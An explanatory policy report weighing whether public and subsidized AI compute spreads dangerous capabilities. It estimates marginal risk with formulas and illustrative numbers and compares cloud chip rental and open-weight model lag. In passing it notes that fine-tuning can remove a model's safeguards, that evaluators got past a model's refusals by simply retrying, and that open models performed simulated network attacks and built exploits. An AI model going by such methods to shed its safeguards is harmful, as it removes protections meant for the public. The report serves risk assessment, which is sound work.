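# Does public and subsidized AI compute spread dangerous capabilities?

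## What is public AI compute, and why might it spread dangerous capability?

Public AI compute is computing power that a government owns or pays for and grants to users free or below cost, so that they can train or run AI models. Most users are university researchers, but start-ups, larger companies and government-backed model developers also receive it. In *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Vipra (2025) apply the term loosely to any initiative that spends government money to give particular groups access to computing resources. The money may buy hardware, rent time on someone else's, or fund vouchers. Governments usually justify the expense by pointing to science, industrial policy or independence from foreign suppliers.

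The spending could also create a safety risk, because computing power is one of the main inputs to AI capability and some capabilities are dangerous. A good enough model can help its user break into computer networks, and might help with the design of a biological weapon. A government that makes computing power cheaper may enable someone to build or modify such a model who otherwise could not. Whether this happens in practice depends largely on the amount of computing power involved.

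### Units and formulas

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The basic unit of work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which many writers abbreviate as "FLOPS", so the two are easy to confuse.

Programmes usually allocate compute in GPU-hours rather than in FLOP. One GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour, and the UK government has offered scientists grants of 200,000 and 1,000,000 GPU-hours. Newer chips do more arithmetic in an hour than older ones, so analysts often convert chips into equivalents of the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. To calculate H100 equivalents, the research institute Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of low-precision operations by the H100's rate and multiplies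 by the number of chips.

Developers and users need compute at three stages: training, fine-tuning and inference. In training, a computer processes an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the text well. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on far less data, to give it a skill or style or to remove its safeguards (the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests). Inference runs the finished model to produce answers or actions. A single answer costs little, but the total cost grows with the number of users and the length of the task. Nagar and Eaves (2025) add in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that extra compute at inference can help a model reason through hard problems, especially in mathematics and programming, so compute can add some capability even after training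 has ended.

Two formulas connect these quantities. The first estimates what a training run needs:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

A token is a word or a piece of one. When the model predicts a token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more, which brings the total to 6 FLOP per parameter per token. (Inference needs only the first step, so it takes about 2.) The estimate counts only active parameters because many recent models use just a fraction of their parameters for each token. It covers one successful run and excludes the failed runs and small experiments that come before it, which are numerous for a developer starting from nothing.

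The second formula gives what a set of chips can supply:

**FLOP delivered = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation**

A chip's peak speed is the theoretical maximum that its manufacturer advertises. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) rates a machine by adding up the peak speeds of its chips. Elon Musk's company xAI owns Colossus, the leading known system in March 2025. The paper rates it at 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second from 200,000 chips, or 10^15 per chip. The chips are probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a later version with more memory and the same peak speed. No training run gets near peak speed, because chips sit idle while data moves between them and while engineers recover from faults. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, commonly between 30% and 50%.

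Suppose a project has 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 720,000 GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation over those 2.6 million seconds, the chips deliver 1,000 × 2.6 million × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 10^24 FLOP. By the first formula, that is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on roughly 2.5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 30 GPU-hours, so the project could train its model once or fine-tune it about 25,000 times. A grant far too small to produce a leading model can therefore still be much more than anyone needs to alter one.

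### How governments provide it

The oldest form of public AI compute is the national research cluster, one or more supercomputers that scientists apply to use. The American version is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which pools federal supercomputers with cloud credits and other resources that companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia donate. It began as a pilot in January 2024. By September 2026, when the National Science Foundation (NSF) set up a permanent operations centre for it, the pilot had supported over 800 research projects and had more than 25 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the centre's budget at $35 million over five years. That money pays for coordination, a portal and user support, and would not buy many chips. Nagar and Eaves calculated in August 2025 that all of NAIRR was equivalent to roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

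Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is of similar size for now. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,444 H100s, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). Researchers, small businesses and start-ups use AIRR for free, and the technology ministry, DSIT (2026), has committed over £1 billion to make it at least twenty times bigger by 2030. The European Union works through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers together with member states. It has deployed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 "AI Factories", which offer free support to smaller firms, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Companies as well as academics may use the European machines, but according to Nagar and Eaves, they must commit to publishing the results.

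With subsidized rental, the government instead pays part of the user's bill at a data centre that it need not own. Davies and Vipra report that India offers compute vouchers under its IndiaAI Mission, alongside an online marketplace where researchers, students and entrepreneurs can find cloud capacity. Several Chinese cities issue vouchers too. China also builds many centres directly, and its cities had opened more than 30 "intelligent computing centres" by the time Nagar and Eaves wrote. The central government is trying to join such centres into a national network from which researchers and firms can buy computing much as they buy electricity. The main safety difference between a cluster and a voucher is who oversees the work. The operator of a research cluster reads a proposal and runs the machine that does the work. Under a voucher scheme, an official may check that the applicant is eligible,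 but a commercial provider runs the job, with whatever screening it applies to its other customers.

In a national model programme, the government picks a few developers and helps them build large models for the country. South Korea is the clearest example. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, including ones led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. It offers them government-paid chips and data, and drops the weakest teams after successive evaluations. The whole purpose of this support is to produce a strong general-purpose model, whereas a research cluster may spend most of its time on weather or protein research.

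Finally, there are very large sites that are mostly still planned. The EU wants up to seven "AI gigafactories", which companies would build and operate. Public bodies would buy computing time in advance to reassure private investors. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum sizes as 75,000 advanced chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) projects that up to €10 billion of European and national money will attract another €20 billion from investors. Open Future counts only about €1 billion as a firm EU commitment, which member states are expected to match, and the rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Bidding on the three larger sites closed on 3 December 2026, while the EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence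 Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) leaves bidding on the smaller ones open until 4 February 2027. Operations should begin within 18 months of selection, so probably in 2028.

The American counterpart is a pair of machines for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Solstice is to have 100,000 Nvidia chips and Equinox 10,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). The department plans for scientists to use them to train "new frontier models" for open science. A frontier model is one of the most capable in the world at a given time. The department expected Equinox in 2026. Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems*, an undated web page, lists both machines as in planning.

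### How much of the world's AI compute is public

Governments once owned most of the large AI supercomputers. In 2019 the leading one was Summit, at the US Department of Energy's laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of global AI computing capacity rose from 40% that year to 80% in 2025. The share rose because companies built faster, not because public capacity shrank. Pilz and colleagues, whose data the estimate uses, found that the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. At those rates, the ratio of the best private machine's performance to the best public machine's doubles about every two years.

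The 80% estimate is somewhat uncertain because the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is broadly representative. Public laboratories tend to announce their machines and submit them to international rankings, while some companies disclose much less. Google, the most important example, says little publicly about where it deploys its own chips. The true public share in 2025 was therefore probably somewhat below the 20% that the estimate implies.

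Newer data point the same way. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments can own only part of the remaining 29%, which also includes the compute of every Chinese company, xAI, the smaller cloud firms and all other private buyers. The newer series does not give the exact public share, because Epoch AI does not separate out the public sector and leaves national laboratories in a residual category.

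Governments also influence the use of AI compute they don't own, by paying for it or supporting it in other ways, though nobody seems to have measured how much. Nvidia uses the label "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support or facilitate. These made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI notes that companies appear to own most of the resulting hardware. When an Indian start-up spends a government voucher at a commercial data centre, the compute it uses also counts as private in ownership statistics.

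### The worry and the reply

Public compute programmes might spread dangerous capabilities because they give computing power to people who could not otherwise afford it. Their sponsors count it a success when those people do something new. NSF credits the NAIRR pilot with enabling activities that "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible to pursue". If that is true of climate models, it could also be true of a model that finds security flaws or designs viruses. More training compute has historically brought large gains in capability, so a cheaper supply should let more organisations reach any given level, including dangerous ones. A recipient that intends no harm, such as a university group or a national champion, might release a capable model's trained parameters, and anyone who downloads them can then fine-tune the safeguards away. A rival state could gain access to compute through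 a front company or a visiting researcher, and a criminal could break into a poorly defended research machine and use its chips. Fine-tuning also takes so little compute that even a modest award might be enough to turn a harmless model into a harmful one.

The reply is that public machines are too small to matter at the frontier and that people who mean harm have easier routes. On this view, the subsidy changes who gets to do science but has almost no effect on who can do damage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents available at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. NAIRR has 5,000 or so, about a three-hundredth of OpenAI's supply, and hundreds of projects share them, so nobody could use them to overtake the leading companies. Criminals and terrorists would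 have little reason to seek a research allocation, which usually requires a written proposal, an institution and a wait, when they can rent chips by the hour from a commercial cloud and download capable models for free.

The argument from size is the weaker half of that reply. The seven planned gigafactories would hold at least 600,000 chips between them, and if each chip is worth two or three H100s, their total would be close to what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI will have more compute by the time they are built, as it expects its data centres to draw more than five times as much power in 2027 as in 2025. But a model can be dangerous without being the most capable in the world, and fine-tuning doesn't require a large machine. The argument from easier routes is stronger because it depends on what a would-be attacker could have obtained without the subsidy, however big the public machines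 become.

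## How can the added risk of a compute subsidy be measured?

Marginal risk is the risk with a programme minus the risk without it. Absolute risk is the total from all sources. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), marginal risk is generally easier to measure. Catastrophes are too rare for analysts to estimate their total probability reliably, but analysts can compare two situations and judge which is worse.

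There seems to be no standard way to make this comparison for compute subsidies. But researchers have worked on a closely related problem in the debate over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### Marginal risk in the debate over open models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes counting only the misuse risk that open models add to what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. For example, an open model may give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but that information is also on the internet. In the paper's six-step method, the analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models make things worse, asks how easily defenders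 could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six did not show that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong. The team also analyzed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models run on a laptop and nobody has a good defence. These judgments date from February 2024 and can become outdated. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that reports of malicious actors using AI in cyberattacks had become more frequent and detailed.

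The US government took up the concept within months, when NTIA (2024), the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, used it in a report that recommended monitoring open models without mandating restrictions on them. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than for search engines and other existing technology, and greater for future open models than for those already released. The agency conceded that these conditions are hard to assess with current evidence, because most research covers models that are already out.

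AI companies now use marginal risk in their safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to relax some safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without comparable protection. In China, the model developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI use marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets a simplified evaluation for models well below the capability of the best closed models, and the most intensive testing and an outside audit for models that exceed it.

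### A formula for subsidies

A model release reaches everyone at once, but a compute programme admits a number of users that its staff can count. This makes the risk easier to break into parts. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe risk modelling as tracing each causal path from a hazard to a harm and then estimating its likelihood and severity. The simplest path for a subsidy is that someone with harmful intent gets in, could not have obtained the compute otherwise, and succeeds because of it:

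**direct risk = users admitted × share with harmful intent × share of those unable to get the compute elsewhere × rise in their chance of success × harm per success**

Each factor in the formula applies only to the people who remain after the previous one. Most academics may be short of compute, but the formula uses the share of *malicious* users who are short of it, which could be very different. That share might be lower than among academics, because a criminal can buy chips with stolen money. It might also be higher than among criminals in general, because someone who writes a false research proposal to get compute has presumably failed to get it in easier ways.

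A subsidy can help an attacker even when the chips are on sale to anyone, so "unable to get the compute elsewhere" can't just mean that nobody else sells it. Williams and colleagues conclude that a company could weaken its safeguards without helping attackers who could already use a rival's unsafe model only if those attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The same conditions apply to chips. A commercial cloud makes a subsidy irrelevant to an attacker only if the attacker knows how to rent there, can do so without much cost or exposure, and has no use for the extra capacity.

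The direct risk leaves out people who never had an allocation but use what the recipients publish. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, raised this possibility before the American programme began. They warned that criminals, propagandists or autocratic governments might misuse general-purpose models trained on its machines. They wanted more review for larger allocations, and a service through which academics could share their models without letting anyone download them. Their concern calls for a second term:

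**publication risk = extra models published × malicious users per model × share of those without an equally good alternative × rise in their chance of success × harm per success**

"Extra" here means models that would not exist without the subsidy. The same term can cover code and datasets. No admissions process limits how many malicious people use these models, and those users need not be skilled. Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and re-release it for ordinary users to run. Intruders who break into a research cluster also don't appear on any list of admitted users, and must be estimated separately.

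### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from data. Suppose a programme admits 10,000 users, of whom 1 in 10,000, or one person, has harmful intent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this person is compute-constrained, meaning that more compute alone would let them achieve more, and that they cannot get it elsewhere. If the allocation then raises their chance of success by 1 percentage point, the programme adds 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 expected successful attacks, or one for every thousand such programmes.

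The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others at their central values. The ranges are illustrative too.

| Factor | Low | Central | High | Extra successes, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users admitted | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.0003 to 0.003 |
| Share with harmful intent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Share compute-constrained | 0.1% | 10% | 50% | 0.00001 to 0.005 |
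| Rise in chance of success | 0.01 points | 1 point | 10 points | 0.00001 to 0.01 |

The risk estimate is a product, so a tenfold error in any factor changes the result tenfold, and the least-known factors add the most uncertainty. The number of users adds the least because the programme has a list of them. Harmful intent and the rise in the chance of success add the most, as the estimate for each could plausibly be wrong by a factor of 100 or more. Raising the compute-constrained share from 10% to its maximum of 100% would increase the result only tenfold, but lowering it could reduce the result to almost nothing. If practically every attacker can rent or download what they need, the programme adds very little direct risk, however many malicious people it admits.

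The programme adds 0.0000000003 expected successes if all four factors are at their low values, and 1.5 if all four are at their high values. This range is too wide to be useful as a forecast, but it does show which facts are worth finding out.

Harm per success varies even more than the other factors. In the central case, the expected loss is $10,000 if each success causes $10 million in harm, and 1,000 deaths if each success kills a million people. But a 1-point rise is much less plausible for an attack that deadly, since the worst attacks are the hardest to carry out. An analyst should therefore run the formula separately for each kind of attack, with its own chance of success, and add up the results.

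The publication risk can easily be larger than the direct risk. Suppose the programme leads to one extra open model and 100 malicious people download it. If one of them had no equally good alternative, and the model raises that person's chance of success by 1 percentage point, it adds 0.01 expected successes, ten times the direct risk. If the model is no better at anything dangerous than models people can already download, it adds roughly no risk.

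### Additionality and timing

Additionality is the share of subsidized activity that would not have happened without the subsidy. If a government pays for 100 training projects and 70 would have gone ahead with other funding, additionality is 30%. People who run subsidy programmes want this figure to be high so that they don't pay for things that would have happened anyway. The direct-risk formula includes additionality for malicious users, which is the share of them who could not get the compute elsewhere.

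Supporters of public compute can't argue both that researchers couldn't do their work without the subsidy and that it makes no difference to attackers because compute is easy to get, unless they can explain why attackers have better access than researchers. An attacker may need far less compute than a research group, or may be willing to steal it. But either explanation needs evidence about attackers, which a programme's average additionality doesn't provide.

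The size of a subsidy does not show how much it changes. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one AI provider and two competing firms that pay to fine-tune its system. In the model, compute subsidies make consumers better off only when the costs of compute and data preparation are low. A subsidy that achieves nothing today could therefore start to work as chips get cheaper. The paper is about consumer welfare, not misuse, but it is a good reason not to treat additionality as fixed.

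Additionality also depends on timing. Some recipients would never have reached a given capability without help, so the subsidy adds an actor. Others would have reached it later, so the subsidy only speeds them up, which is common when costs fall quickly. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that pace, a subsidy that quadruples the compute recipients can afford lets them reach the capability about a year sooner, and a tenfold increase lets them reach it about 20 months sooner. This assumes that their own budget stays the same and that only compute is holding them back.

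A subsidy can add much less risk if the group it helps would soon have got the compute anyway. Suppose a group would make one attempt a year for ten years, and the extra compute would add 1 percentage point to its chance of success each time. If the group could never have got the compute otherwise, the subsidy adds 0.1 expected successes. If it would have got the same compute six months later, the subsidy adds 0.005, a twentieth as much. However, those early months may be unusually dangerous. If defenders need half a year to patch the software that the group is attacking, most of the damage could occur during that time.

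### Objections

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the concept altogether and calls it an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It imagines a virus laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. Few people would let that laboratory carry on because others were just as careless. This is a fair objection to using marginal risk to justify building or releasing a dangerous system, and NTIA similarly wrote that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another. The objection is weaker against using marginal risk as a measurement, since a government that wants to know what its subsidy does has to compare the world with and without it.

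Small risks also add up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that successive releases can substantially increase total risk even if each one looks acceptable. The same could happen with subsidies. If 100 programmes like the one in the example each admitted 10,000 new users a year for ten years, together they would add one expected success, which means about a 63% chance of at least one. The obvious answer is to add up the risks and limit the total.

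Adding up the risk from each programme separately understates the total when an attacker could use one programme in place of another. If any of ten national programmes would do, each government can truthfully report that closing its own would change nothing, even though together they supply the attacker. Williams and colleagues give a legal parallel: a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that it made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. Governments would have to compare the risk with all the programmes to the risk with none, as well as measure how much each programme adds to the rest.

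The baseline also rises as more dangerous models become available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline of, for example, 2023 technology with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Every model can look safe against the newer baseline while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence (2025)* calls such comparisons between successive open-weight releases a "slippery slope" because nobody can withdraw the earlier ones.

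Today's baseline is still the right one for a funding decision, since refusing a grant won't remove any model from the internet. But a programme should not count its own past output as part of the baseline. If a public cluster trains a capable open model this year, a slightly better one next year will seem to add almost no risk, although the programme is responsible for both. Analysts can catch this by also reporting the risk relative to a fixed year. If that total rises, it is a reason to spend more on defences, whatever the government decides about compute.

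Averages are misleading when the worst outcomes are rare and enormous. Suppose that one in every thousand successes killed 10 million people. The example would then imply a one-in-a-million chance of that disaster and an average of ten deaths, even though ten deaths is not one of the possible outcomes. Governments may reasonably refuse to treat this risk the same as ten certain deaths. Analysts can still use the formula if they report the probability of the worst outcomes separately and officials set a maximum for it.

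A clean record offers little reassurance about such events. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report on open-weight models, argues that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. Even if 10,000 users pass through a programme without an incident, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That limit is 3,000 times the rate of extra successes in the example, and it assumes that the programme would have noticed an incident.

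Finally, some users of public compute work on defending against attacks. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot weigh benefits against risks, which is a serious gap for a subsidy whose users are nearly all honest. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 users work on security, 10% of them could not have got the compute elsewhere, and each of those ten people prevents 0.001 successful attacks. The programme then prevents 0.01 attacks, ten times as many as its direct risk adds. Tse and colleagues caution that, with open-weight models, the net effect depends on whether defences spread faster than the capabilities that attackers gain. The estimate must also count only the security projects that could not have got compute elsewhere, just as it counts only the attackers who could not. And the attacks prevented must be comparable to the attacks added, because stopping ten data thefts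 does not make up for one epidemic.

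## What can anyone already get from commercial clouds and open-weight models?

In December 2026, anyone with a payment card can rent a few AI chips by the hour, and anyone can download a model about as good as the best commercial models from four to ten months earlier. A compute subsidy adds risk only to the extent that it gives people something better than this. Renting hundreds of chips for a few weeks is harder than renting a few, and for most of 2026 it was much harder than you would guess from the advertised prices.

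### What the chips cost

The H100 is still commonly rented, although Nvidia has since released the faster B200 and B300. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for mid-October. An index of actual deals at "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour. The median advertised price across 34 providers was $3.53, which is probably closer to what a newcomer without bargaining power would pay. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for the B200 in late November. A B200 does a little over twice as much arithmetic per hour as an H100, so at these prices it is cheaper to train a model on H100s.

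Rental prices rose for most of the year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Coding agents, image and video generators and the growing use of open models took up spare capacity, while expensive memory chips led some operators to delay new clusters. Most observers had expected older chips to get cheaper as Blackwell arrived. B200 prices kept rising after March. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* (2026), an item from a Chinese technology news site, cites figures from the data firm Silicon Data showing that B200 prices rose 28% for immediate rental, 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts between May and November.

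The table shows what three sizes of allocation would cost at these rates. One million GPU-hours is the larger of the two British grants, and 6 million is about what all of Isambard-AI can supply in a month and a half.

| GPU-hours | Equivalent to | H100 at $2.74 | H100 at $3.53 | B200 at $9.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 64 chips for 16 days | $68,500 | $88,250 | $238,000 |
| 1 million | 1,000 chips for 6 weeks | $2.7 million | $3.5 million | $9.5 million |
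| 6 million | 5,000 chips for 7 weeks | $16.4 million | $21.2 million | $57.1 million |

The H100 columns may be too low for December. In late November, SpaceX was looking for tenants for about 50,000 H200s that the AI developer Anthropic had decided not to keep. It asked about $5 per GPU-hour, some 23% below the going rate, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%* (2026). That implies a going rate near $6.50 for the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100, so a million GPU-hours would cost about $6.5 million. Rental deals are private and each index samples different ones, so any single price could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

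Even so, the smallest allocation costs about as much as a year's salary, which a small business or a successful criminal group could afford. The 30 or so GPU-hours for the fine-tuning run in the first section would cost around $100. Almost no one except governments and well-funded companies could afford the largest allocation.

### Whether a small buyer could get them

Buyers can get these prices only if a provider is willing to sell. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s early in the year, half the providers it asked had sold out. Every type of chip offered for hourly rental had run out, and customers who already had some were keeping them. Most large neoclouds preferred contracts of at least a year. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote in the spring that CoreWeave, one of the biggest, had raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three.

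The cause was partly financial. Lenders prefer to fund a new cluster when a large customer has already promised to rent it for five years, so providers built for those customers and had little left for anyone else. In July, SemiAnalysis said the market's most pressing problem was access for renters other than the big AI labs and cloud companies. Even well-funded start-ups struggled to rent because they wanted large clusters on short contracts.

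The shortage began to ease in November. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on SemiAnalysis data, reports that contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell 10% in one month, the first monthly drop on record for most contracts. It attributes the drop to new supply rather than weaker demand. An Nvidia programme is bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity online, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts and plans to offer short-term rentals. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* (2026) also describes a sudden excess of supply.

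Small buyers seem to have gained the most. 钛媒体 reported that SpaceX cut its rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers pay. Musk said prices were falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips without demanding network requirements, while large clusters with fast connections were still getting more expensive. Musk has an interest in how people see the market because he sells this capacity, but SpaceX's price cut is consistent with his claim about small clusters.

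Single chips are the easiest to find. On 3 December, *Cloud GPU Rental* (2026), a live price index, listed 82 offers from marketplaces and smaller clouds, 32 of them for H100s, H200s and similar chips. The cheapest per gigabyte of memory was an AMD MI300X, at $0.50 per hour for the whole chip. A posted price doesn't guarantee that a chip is available, because hourly providers seldom change their prices and tend to run out instead. Someone who needs one server for an afternoon can keep trying or use an older chip, but neither option helps much with a job that needs 1,000 chips for six weeks.

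### What a free allocation is worth when chips are scarce

Scarcity is a good reason not to treat the cloud as a full substitute for public compute. If a researcher or an attacker can't rent chips at any reasonable price, a public allocation gives them compute they would not otherwise have had, and the allocation's list price understates its value.

The 25,000 GPU-hours in the table would cost $68,500 at $2.74 per hour. A buyer who wants 64 chips for 16 days but must sign for a full year has to pay for 560,000 GPU-hours, or about $1.5 million, which is 22 times the list price. The buyer could instead rent a single eight-chip server for a year at about $190,000 and finish the work in four months, if the job fits on it. Subletting the unused time is another option, and SemiAnalysis has heard of renters doing this. During the shortage, replacing a free allocation of this size could therefore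 have cost three to twenty times the list price.

In a shortage, a place on a public cluster can expand access to compute much more than a voucher, even if both cost the government the same amount. The cluster place comes with chips that the government already controls, but a voucher holder still has to find a provider and faces the same minimum contracts and waiting lists as everyone else.

The premium also depends on the size of the job. It is close to zero for fine-tuning a model for a few hours. It was probably highest in 2026 for jobs that need dozens to thousands of chips for days or weeks, which are too big for the hourly market and too short for the contract market. The premium should shrink during 2027 if prices for small clusters keep falling, though it may still be growing for the largest jobs.

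### What cloud providers check

An attacker who can afford to rent chips may still avoid it for fear of leaving a trail. Marketplaces that rent single chips generally ask new customers for an email address and a way to pay, but not what the chips are for. The bank that issued a payment card knows whose it is, but a criminal may well be using someone else's. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report those who train large models, but a year later the rule had not been adopted.

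Larger rentals get more scrutiny, mostly for commercial reasons. Sellers negotiate each deal individually and often want part of the money in advance, so they have good reason to find out who the customer is. Export law adds another check. According to 华尔街见闻, the latest American rules have left providers looking for new tenants for about 300 megawatts of capacity that overseas customers used to rent. Such rules may keep a foreign company from renting a large cluster, but they do little to stop someone from renting eight chips for a harmful purpose.

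### How far open models trail closed ones

Most people who want a capable model don't need to train one. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At 40% utilisation that is about 4 million H100-hours, or $11 million at October's price, before counting staff, data and failed runs. Anyone can download the model for free. The baseline therefore depends on how good such models are. Researchers usually measure this by how far their capabilities lag behind those of the best closed models, which users can reach only through a service that the developer controls.

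The shortest estimate for 2026 comes from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), which uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for models). From January to May 2026, the best open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. The lag can look longer for individual models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the margin of error on Kimi's score runs from 148 to 159, so single comparisons like this are very rough.

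Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are somewhat longer for hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) reports that in October the best open model on a cybersecurity version of the index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score matched that of the best closed models 6 to 7 months earlier. The Decoder reports a similar lag of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, which rates models by how long their tasks would take a human. The length of task that the best models can manage has also been doubling every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long.

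In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's June model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up on its tests. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

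These models are also cheap to use and do little to prevent misuse. A long network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. AISI estimates the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by trying again. Epoch AI has since used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

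The longest estimate of the lag between closed and open models comes from a comparison of 17 benchmarks with about 110 data points. The lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a benchmark and an open model passing the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek R1 reached in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. For 2026, the lag was 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. By this method, the lag was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

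### Why the estimates differ

The difference between public and private benchmarks is the most informative, because the method is the same for both. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can practise on similar tasks. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) suspects that the leading Chinese developers of open models focus slightly more on benchmarks than American labs do, because they want to appear close behind. But Lambert also considers the models strong and calls it naive to attribute their success to benchmark focus alone. If practice explains much of the difference, open models are further behind in real use than Epoch AI's figure of four months.

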